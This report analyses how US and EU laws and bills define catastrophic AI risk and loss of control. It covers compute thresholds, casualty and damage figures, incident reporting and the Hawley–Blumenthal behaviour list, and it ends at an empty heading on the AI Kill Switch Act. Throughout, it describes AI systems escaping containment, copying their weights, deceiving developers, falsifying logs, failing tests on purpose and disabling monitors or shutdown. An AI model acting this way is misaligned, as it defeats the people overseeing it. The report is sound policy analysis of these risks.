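# How Legislation Defines Catastrophic and Uncontrollable AI Risk

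## What legal definitions of AI danger do, and how they arose

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day. Most AI legislation concerns familiar harms such as fraud, faked images and discrimination. A smaller group of laws and bills addresses the risk that a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, or that people could lose control of the model itself.

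No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws and bills describe, so drafters have had to define one in advance, and their definitions differ. Several laws define it by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage. Some bills list behaviours, such as resisting a shutdown, while others use traits such as self-awareness or self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other computers. The most sweeping proposal would ban AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks.

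### How a statute uses definitions

A statute usually lists defined terms near its beginning, and each term has its listed meaning throughout that statute, even if people use it differently elsewhere. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The same article covered a bill to ban superintelligence. A court applying that bill would use the bill's definition of the term rather than the president's.

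Legal definitions of AI danger have two functions. Scope definitions specify which developers or systems a law covers, and threat definitions specify which harms, behaviours or traits count as the danger. Neither has any effect until the statute adds a trigger, which is an event or finding that leads to a duty, an order, a ban or a penalty.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025, hosted by the policy archive AGORA), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows how a bill's scope, threat definition and obligations fit together. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce. Its main threat definition, "adverse AI incident", includes loss of control, deception of operators, weaponisation by an adversary,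 threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or other materials on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

In this bill, size alone triggers the developer's duties. A company whose model has never shown bad behaviour must still take part, and if the testers find any, the bill requires a report and recommendations but no automatic shutdown. The threat definition mainly determines what the testers look for. Its breadth therefore does fairly little harm, since a vague item on the list takes up some testing time and perhaps makes part of a report unclear.

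The threat definition in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have much greater legal consequences. According to the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled by the law firm Steptoe, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could last 45 days if based on a preliminary determination and 90 days if based on a full written finding. Penalties would run up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The Secretary could therefore take a safe product off the market if the definition is over-inclusive (catches harmless cases), or lack the power to act in an emergency that Congress had in mind if it is under-inclusive (misses dangerous cases).

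The wording of a definition matters even more in a criminal ban. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill from September 2026, uses nearly the same words, with "a broad range of" in place of "most". Suppose a company builds a model that outperforms most professionals at mathematics, programming and law but cannot run a small shop for a month without going wrong. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it matches human cognitive performance. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which also requires two further characteristics, Energy Department officials could debate the question for a year and then report both views to Congress. Under the ban, the answer could decide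 whether the developers had committed a crime. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Because criminal penalties are so severe, American courts demand more precision of criminal statutes and can strike one down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

### Training compute and the thresholds

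Most scope definitions now use the same measurement, which takes some background to understand. A trained AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computers can run the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill therefore includes weights among the materials the government may demand, and treats an open-source release as a deployment.

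Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this adjustment takes. Engineers commonly estimate it with a simple product:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training data

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act, so the Act's rules for the largest models cover the model, but it is below the 10²⁶ threshold in several American texts, whose rules therefore don't. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take nearly four months on 25,000 advanced chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

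Compute is a practical measure for drafters because a company can calculate it before training starts and a regulator can check the figure against records of chips and running time, whereas nobody can measure dangerousness that way. Compute has also tracked ability reasonably well, since developers have generally built more capable models by training on a larger scale.

But the number of operations tracks a model's ability only loosely, and less closely over time. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a capable model can fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips let more companies exceed it. Drafters have responded in several ways. New York's law adds a revenue test, placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MultiState's *New York AI Policy Overview*. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would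 let the Secretary of Energy propose a new scope definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official update the thresholds. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, contains no fixed number and leaves the Commerce Department to write one, according to Steptoe.

The EU treats its compute threshold more flexibly than the American texts do. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer may argue otherwise. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

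### The general meaning of loss of control

A compute threshold identifies large models but does not describe what they might do wrong. Lawmakers have also tried to describe the dangers themselves, and loss of control is the hardest to put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, defines it in a way most researchers would recognise. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

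An AI agent that deletes the wrong files, or ignores an instruction until an engineer stops it, does not meet this demanding standard, because the engineer can easily regain control. The report also says that loss of control would require AI systems to have capabilities that could seriously undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In February, it judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and it recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely that is.

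The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar than the scientific report. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code as describing the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the loss to be lasting, so it would cover a model that its developer could not reliably shut down for one afternoon, a case that falls well short of the scientific report's definition. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets the bar lower still, since its list of behaviours includes deviation from rules that operators have set. Depending on the document, "loss of control" can therefore mean anything from a program breaking its operator's rules to an irreversible disaster.

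### From the executive order of 2023 to the bills of 2026

The idea entered American federal policy through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general models that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were powerful cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

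An executive order directs federal agencies under powers that Congress has already granted, and a later president can cancel it. Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025. But its 10²⁶ figure reappears in state laws and federal bills, and both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Sanders–Casar summary, like the order, cover AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the feared abilities.

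The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which defined the threat by mass casualties and large financial damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, centred on disclosure and incident reports. New York followed with the RAISE Act in 2025. MultiState notes that New York's governor agreed to sign it on condition that it be amended, and the state enacted the amendments in early 2026. From 1 January 2027, when the amended law takes effect, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

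Congress had the Hawley–Blumenthal bill from September 2025, but more federal bills followed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a risky system restricted or shut down (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act arrived on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced "forthcoming legislation" to ban artificial superintelligence (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act the same day. It would provide voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according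 to Common Dreams.

None of this became law in the autumn. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the White House instead signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies. In October, three federal bodies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same roundup describes a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which a federal court could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk above stated casualty or damage figures. Abroad, 20 governments and the EU adopted A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Buza and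 Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

These documents differ widely in legal force, though news coverage tends to treat them alike. Enacted law binds the companies it covers once it takes effect. An introduced bill has a number and a committee but binds nobody, and an announced bill may have neither. An amendment takes effect only if the legislature enacts it, as New York did. Official guidance can shape what companies do. In Europe, a company may decline to sign the code, but following it helps the company show that it complies with the AI Act.

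| Instrument | Date | Sponsor or body | Type of threat definition | Legal consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | President Biden | Dangerous capabilities, including evasion of human control | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 2024 | California legislature | Deaths and damage | Safety plans, shutdown capability, penalties | Vetoed September 2024 |
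| EU AI Act | 2024 | European Union | "Systemic risk" from high-impact capabilities | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, fines | Enacted law |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | Named risks, including loss of control | A voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act | Official guidance |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | California | Deaths and damage | Published safety framework, incident reports, civil penalties | Enacted law |
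| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | List of behaviours and other incidents; separate definition of superintelligence | Compulsory federal testing, deployment bar, daily fines | Introduced bill |
| RAISE Act | 2025 | New York | Catastrophic risk | Published safety framework, incident reports | Enacted law, amended in early 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
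| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | Reps. Lieu and Moran | "Covered incident" | Shutdown capability, government orders, civil penalties | Introduced bill |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan | Catastrophic risk | Audits, incident reports, suspension orders, criminal penalties | Introduced bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | Human-level or greater ability, or capacity to disempower humanity | Permanent ban, temporary pause on advanced AI, prison terms | Announced bill; unveiled 23 September without a number |
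| Practices for AI agent incidents | October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA (US agencies) | Incidents during training and testing | None; voluntary | Official guidance |

The federal bills have little time left. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. After November's elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). That removes one obstacle to the Sanders–Casar ban, which Cappelletti had given long odds in a Republican Congress. However, most Senate bills still need 60 votes to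 advance, and Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, keeps the veto.

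## Defining catastrophic risk by deaths and damage

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act in Congress all define an AI danger as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than a stated number of people, or destroy more than a stated value of property. Courts already know how to measure both kinds of harm. Coroners establish how people died, and judges and insurers routinely put a value on damaged property.

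Defining catastrophic risk by deaths and damage also lets a court avoid questions about AI that scientists still dispute. If a model shuts down a hospital network and 60 patients die, a judge can find that more than 50 people died without deciding whether the model is intelligent or self-aware. A count of deaths is less likely to become outdated than a description of the most advanced AI of 2026.

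The advantage of using figures is greatest after a disaster, but these laws mostly apply before one. A developer deciding whether to release a model must estimate the likelihood of deaths that have not happened. This makes the clauses around the figures important, because they list which causes count, specify how the model must be connected to the harm, and exclude certain cases.

### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

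The definitions derive from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which defined "critical harm" and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed. He signed that later bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines "catastrophic risk" instead. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

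New York made the same change within months. The New York State Senate's original *RAISE act* (2025) defined critical harm and prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul required brought the act closer to California's law. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the prohibition, and its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word.

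U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a long discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. One part became the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The AI Kill Switch Act also contains damage figures.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Listed causes | Causal link | Exclusions |
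|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (mass casualties only); cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity | "Caused or materially enabled" by the model | Publicly accessible information; other software to which the model contributed nothing material; harms the developer's own activities did not cause or enable |
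| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | The same four kinds of weapon; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | "Caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of the model, with a stricter test if another person intervened | No separate list |
| SB 53 (2025) and amended RAISE Act (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | "Materially contribute", in a single incident | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; other software, as in SB 1047 |
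| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53, but any weapons help that is "not publicly available" | "As a result of" the model's conduct | Lawful federal activity |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in the June draft, plus help with cyber weapons | "Materially contribute", in a single incident | The same three as SB 53 |

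### What counts towards the figures

SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a court would have had to choose a number. The later texts set a number and count both deaths and serious injuries toward it. Under SB 53, an incident with 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries exceeds the threshold of 50. None of the later texts defines a serious injury, which could matter if a poisoning made hundreds of people ill but most recovered within a week.

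The definitions don't always make clear which losses count as damage. New York's original law counted "damages to rights in money or property", while SB 53 and the texts modelled on it count damage to property or its loss, and include intangible property. A destroyed customer database easily fits that wording. The sales that a shop loses while its systems are down fit less well, although they may be the larger part of the losses from a cyberattack.

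New York's amended law and the FRONTIER Act exclude falls in share value from the losses they count. Without that exclusion, a 1 percent drop in the share price of a $200 billion company would count as a $2 billion loss, twice the $1 billion threshold. Embarrassing news about a model could cause such a drop without endangering anyone.

### The listed causes

A large number of deaths meets the definition only if the harm comes about in one of the listed ways. Since 2024, the lists have become narrower in some respects and wider in others.

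SB 1047 and New York's first law covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, along with cyberattacks. A business owner might, for example, order an AI system to burn down a rival's warehouses with drones, then leave it to work alone. If the fires destroyed $2 billion of goods and hurt nobody, the arson would meet the older definitions. It would probably not meet SB 53's, because arson is not on the list and the system did not evade its user's control.

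SB 1047 covered crimes a model committed with "limited" human oversight, but the later texts cover them only if there was no meaningful oversight. A hacker who directs a model step by step, choosing each target, might therefore escape SB 53's cyberattack clause. SB 1047 addressed this case by covering models that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would address it by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model must not help build or release.

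The crime clauses also weaken the claim that a harm definition need not settle what AI is. They require a court to ask whether what the model did would be a crime if a human had done it. Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind. A human who cut the power to an intensive care ward while trying to reduce an electricity bill could be guilty of murder or of no crime, depending on what that person knew and wanted. If a model did the same, the court would have to infer something similar about the model, perhaps from the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. The clauses on cyberattacks and evasion raise less of this problem, since neither refers to a human crime.

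### Causation, probability and exclusions

Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to solve a problem in growing a pathogen and then kills 80 people, but investigators find that the group would have solved the problem a month later without the model. California's SB 53 would still cover the deaths if the model's help materially contributed to them. The June draft in Congress required the deaths to occur "as a result of" the model's conduct, which gives the developer a better defence. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the similar phrase "results from" in a drug statute to mean that the death would not have happened without the drug. The FRONTIER Act returned to SB 53's wording.

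New York's first law protected developers more than the other laws did when another person inflicted the harm. It attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended law dropped this test, perhaps because it no longer forbids risky deployments, which makes a rule for assigning blame less necessary.

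SB 53, New York's amended law and both federal texts require a risk to be "foreseeable and material", but none sets a minimum probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a release will kill 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths. Many engineers would call that risk material, while a company might reply that a 99.9 percent chance of no deaths is a good safety record. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this for its largest developers by having licensed outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A model expected to bring great medical advances could therefore pass with more risk than a model with trivial benefits.

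Two exclusions in SB 53 remove cases in which the model made little difference. The first covers information that the public could already find in much the same form without using a foundation model. It applies when a model repeats a page of a chemistry textbook, but probably not when a model assembles a working procedure from forty separate papers, because nobody had published the procedure in that form. The second covers harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, such as harm from a hacking tool that used the model only to translate its menus.

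The exclusion for lawful federal activity keeps a lawful military strike from counting as an AI catastrophe, even if a frontier model chose the target and more than 50 people died.

### Evasion of control as a cause

SB 1047 and New York's first law did not list evasion of control as a cause of critical harm, though New York's law required developers to test whether a model could evade control in ways that raised the risk of such harm. SB 53 does list evasion, alongside weapons and autonomous crimes, and covers a model that evades the control of either its developer or its user.

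Under SB 53, a model's evasion of control is not by itself a catastrophic risk. If a model copies its weights to a rented server and runs there for a month without harming anyone, its developer has lost control of that copy by any ordinary standard. But the escape is a catastrophic risk under the law only if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

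The clause widens the definition in one respect, because harm caused by a model that has evaded control can qualify even if the model did not commit a crime or launch a cyberattack. For example, if such a model accidentally overloaded a power grid and sixty people died, the case would qualify because the model had evaded control.

### Reportable incidents

Each text also lists events that developers must report to the authorities, including some well short of a catastrophe. SB 1047 and New York's first law had similar lists. Both included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of safety controls. Developers had to report such an event if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if it hurt nobody.

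SB 53's list of reportable incidents is more demanding. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The remaining item, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's amended law uses the same list but sets a 72-hour deadline.

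The deception item depends indirectly on the harm figures. If a model falsifies a log to hide that it used more computing power than allowed, it has deceived its developer and undermined monitoring. But the developer must report this only if it also shows a materially greater chance of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the deception item, with the same conditions, but removes the injury requirement from the other two. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had happened. The bill does not define loss of control, so developers might not know whether ten minutes outside a test environment would count. Since a missed report could cost up to $1 million a day, cautious companies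 would probably report doubtful cases. The June draft also included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Users constantly trick models into ignoring their safeguards, so that item could have sent the government more reports than it could handle, and the July bill leaves it out.

### An attack that costs $400 million

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions differ. An AI agent, working without human supervision, breaks into several payment companies and destroys their records. The attack causes $400 million in damage but hurts nobody. In this example, the model behind the agent is large and expensive enough for every text to cover it.

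The attack meets none of the harm definitions. SB 1047 comes closest, with a threshold only $100 million above the attack's cost. California's attorney general might have argued that the attack fell under the bill's final category, which covers other harms of comparable severity, but a court would probably have refused to let a general clause lower the dollar figure that the legislature had set in a specific clause. An attack costing $700 million would have met SB 1047's definition and no other.

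Suppose the agent carries out three such attacks, causing $1.2 billion in total damage. SB 1047 expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks", and neither New York's first law nor the June draft requires the damage to come from a single incident. Under SB 53, New York's amended law and the FRONTIER Act, the damage can be added together only if the attacks are a single incident, a term none of these texts defines. Three break-ins over one weekend with the same stolen password might qualify, but three in different months probably would not.

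Whether the developer must report the original $400 million attack depends on how it began.

| Text | If a criminal ordered the attack | If the model had evaded its developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Perhaps, if critical safeguards failed and the risk of critical harm demonstrably rose | Yes, if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rose |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Probably, as unauthorised use showing an increased risk | Yes, if it showed an increased risk |
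| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | No | Only if the model also deceived its developer, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, if the model's safeguards failed | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | Yes, within 72 hours |

Under SB 53, a model could escape and destroy records worth $400 million without its developer having to report it, but the developer would have to report a much smaller escape that broke one person's arm.

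The attack could nevertheless reveal a catastrophic risk. If the same agent could plausibly attack a target three times as large, damage of $1.2 billion is foreseeable. A large Californian developer would then have to deal with that possibility under its framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could cite the attack as evidence for an emergency order against the model.

### Whether the figures apply too late

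The obvious objection to a harm threshold is that it covers loss of control only after the results are already disastrous. Thresholds suit accidents that end, such as a chemical plant explosion, after which investigators count the victims and regulators improve the rules. An AI system outside anyone's control could go on causing harm after the fiftieth death, and if regaining control is impossible, better rules will come too late. Requiring the harm to come from a single incident adds to the problem, because a system that gradually took over a company's accounts, suppliers and security might never cause one large event.

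As written, these laws regulate foreseeable risk and do not wait for harm to occur. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk before they deploy a model and to manage the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model before anyone had been hurt. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable chance of harm, the Secretary could argue that one is present as soon as somebody can foresee the harm, though a court might well insist on more urgency.

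Defenders can also point to the incident reports, which are meant to reach the authorities before a catastrophe. This is a good answer for the FRONTIER Act, which would require reports of even harmless escapes. It is much weaker for SB 53 and New York's amended law. They require reports long before fifty people have died, but a loss of control without deception becomes reportable only once it has injured someone.

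Early reports also depend on developers noticing incidents and admitting to them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to enforce the law through press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The FRONTIER Act would add annual independent audits for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, which would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers would have to report incidents but would not need an audit, so the Commerce Department would depend largely on them to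 recognise a loss of control and report it.

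## Defining loss of control by what the AI does

Two federal proposals, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 and the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, define loss of control by the behaviour that leads to it. Both list things an AI system might do as it escapes human direction, such as rewriting its own safety rules or interfering with a shutdown, and would cover such behaviour even if it hurt nobody.

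Defining loss of control by what the AI does can let officials act earlier, while the AI is easier to stop. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers disables its monitoring software on Monday and does no damage until Friday. An engineer can probably still switch it off on Monday, but by Friday it may have created new accounts and moved its work elsewhere. If officials must show a foreseeable risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, they will struggle on Monday, because a disabled monitor is weak evidence of future casualties. They could rely on the server logs if they only had to show that the agent disabled its monitor.

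Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made a similar argument after several AI agents had escaped containment. LawAI quotes Arnold as calling for mandatory incident reporting and government response powers to be "in place before the next major incident".

Software misbehaves constantly, and nearly always harmlessly, which makes it difficult to define loss of control by behaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, warn that without a workable definition, people may raise alarms over minor events and the public may stop taking loss of control seriously. They sort cases by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than the government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage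 and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A definition based on behaviour has to include some deviations, because a system that later does something worse may at first cause only deviations.

### The seven alternatives in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

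- (A) behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- (B) deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- (C) alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- (D) operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended
- (E) pursues goals different from the ones they intended
- (F) subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- (G) "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

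Items C and F are closest to researchers' concerns, because engineers cannot rely on a safeguard that the system can change or evade. Items A, B and D are far broader. A chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator set a limit of 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions, and a shop's customer-service bot that helps a child with homework has probably gone beyond its intended scope. The definition doesn't require the behaviour to last or be hard to correct.

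The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour meant to deceive designers or operators. Its two examples are hiding true capabilities and objectives, and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The definition overlaps with item F, but neither fully covers the other. A model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills is scheming, though it may not have subverted any mechanism. An agent that openly switches off its monitor has subverted oversight without deceiving anyone.

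The bill's broader term "adverse AI incident" covers both terms. It also covers attempts, so an agent that tries to disable its monitor and fails has still caused an adverse incident. The definition also includes the erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, but the drafters joined the three with "and" rather than "or". Read literally, that item would not cover a system that badly damaged civil liberties without harming competition or labour markets.

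### Whether "otherwise" narrows the list

Only item G mentions harm to humanity. If that condition applied to the whole list, the definition would no longer cover the long-winded chatbot and would be much closer to what researchers mean by loss of control. The best argument for this reading relies on the word "otherwise". A rule against shouting, running "or otherwise disturbing the patients" implies that shouting and running disturb patients. By the same logic, the first six items could be examples of unpredictable behaviour that harms humanity.

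The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) gives this argument little support, although it is the obvious precedent on "otherwise". The Court considered a zoo sign telling visitors not to pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may disturb it but has not broken the rule, because eating lunch is so unlike the listed acts. In that example, the specific items narrow the general one at the end. The same reasoning would narrow item G of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, perhaps to harmful behaviour that also departs from what people intended, but it would not change items A to F.

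A better precedent is *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the last item on a list limit the earlier ones. A statute listed six kinds of loss that an offender had to repay to a victim, and only the last contained the phrase "as a proximate result of the offense". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had applied the phrase to the last item alone. The Supreme Court applied it to every category of loss, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's summary of the ruling (2014).

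*Paroline* is still an imperfect match, because the Court also relied on words that governed the whole list, "costs incurred by the victim", which it took to mean costs resulting from the crime. The Hawley–Blumenthal list opens with no comparable words about harm, and its items have their own verbs and are separated by semicolons. Under a traditional rule, a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it, although the treatise quoted in *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent* calls the rule "not inflexible". The Congressional Research Service notes that jurists disagree about which of these interpretive rules are valid and when to use them.

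*Fischer* also supports an argument against the narrower reading, because the Court wanted every part of a statute to have some effect. If all seven items required unpredictable behaviour harmful to humanity, item G alone would cover everything on the list, and Congress would have had little reason to write the other six. A court would therefore probably conclude that items A to F do not require harm.

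A developer might have a stronger argument based on the ordinary meaning of the term being defined. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it refused to apply a very broad statutory definition to a woman who had tried to give a rival a rash. A court could similarly doubt that Congress meant "loss of control" to include a chatbot that exceeds a word limit.

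### What the Energy Department would do with the definition

Courts might never have to settle this, because the bill attaches no penalty to a loss-of-control scenario. The definition would guide the Energy Department's testing and data collection. Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect real attackers to use. Congress would receive a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, with yearly updates. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

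The fine of at least $1 million a day applies only to developers that refuse to take part, so a developer that cooperated fully could deploy a model that had subverted its shutdown mechanism in every test.

A broad definition is useful for testing. If the department counted only behaviour harmful to humanity, it would have almost nothing to count, whereas it could use data on small deviations to see whether larger ones were becoming more likely. It would need to record each behaviour separately, however, because a total that combined chatbots exceeding word limits with agents disabling monitors would be useless.

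The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, praised the bill for directing tests towards loss of control and scheming. But in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI objected that the bill would not require disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. The department could probably request materials before training starts, because the bill treats anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer. However, the department would first have to know about the run, and the bill does not require companies to announce one.

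The definition would matter more if Congress later reused it in a law with penalties, which is a real possibility because the department's plan must recommend licensing and other forms of oversight. Whether a company had broken the law would then depend on a list written to help testers notice certain AI behavior.

### The four covered incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act

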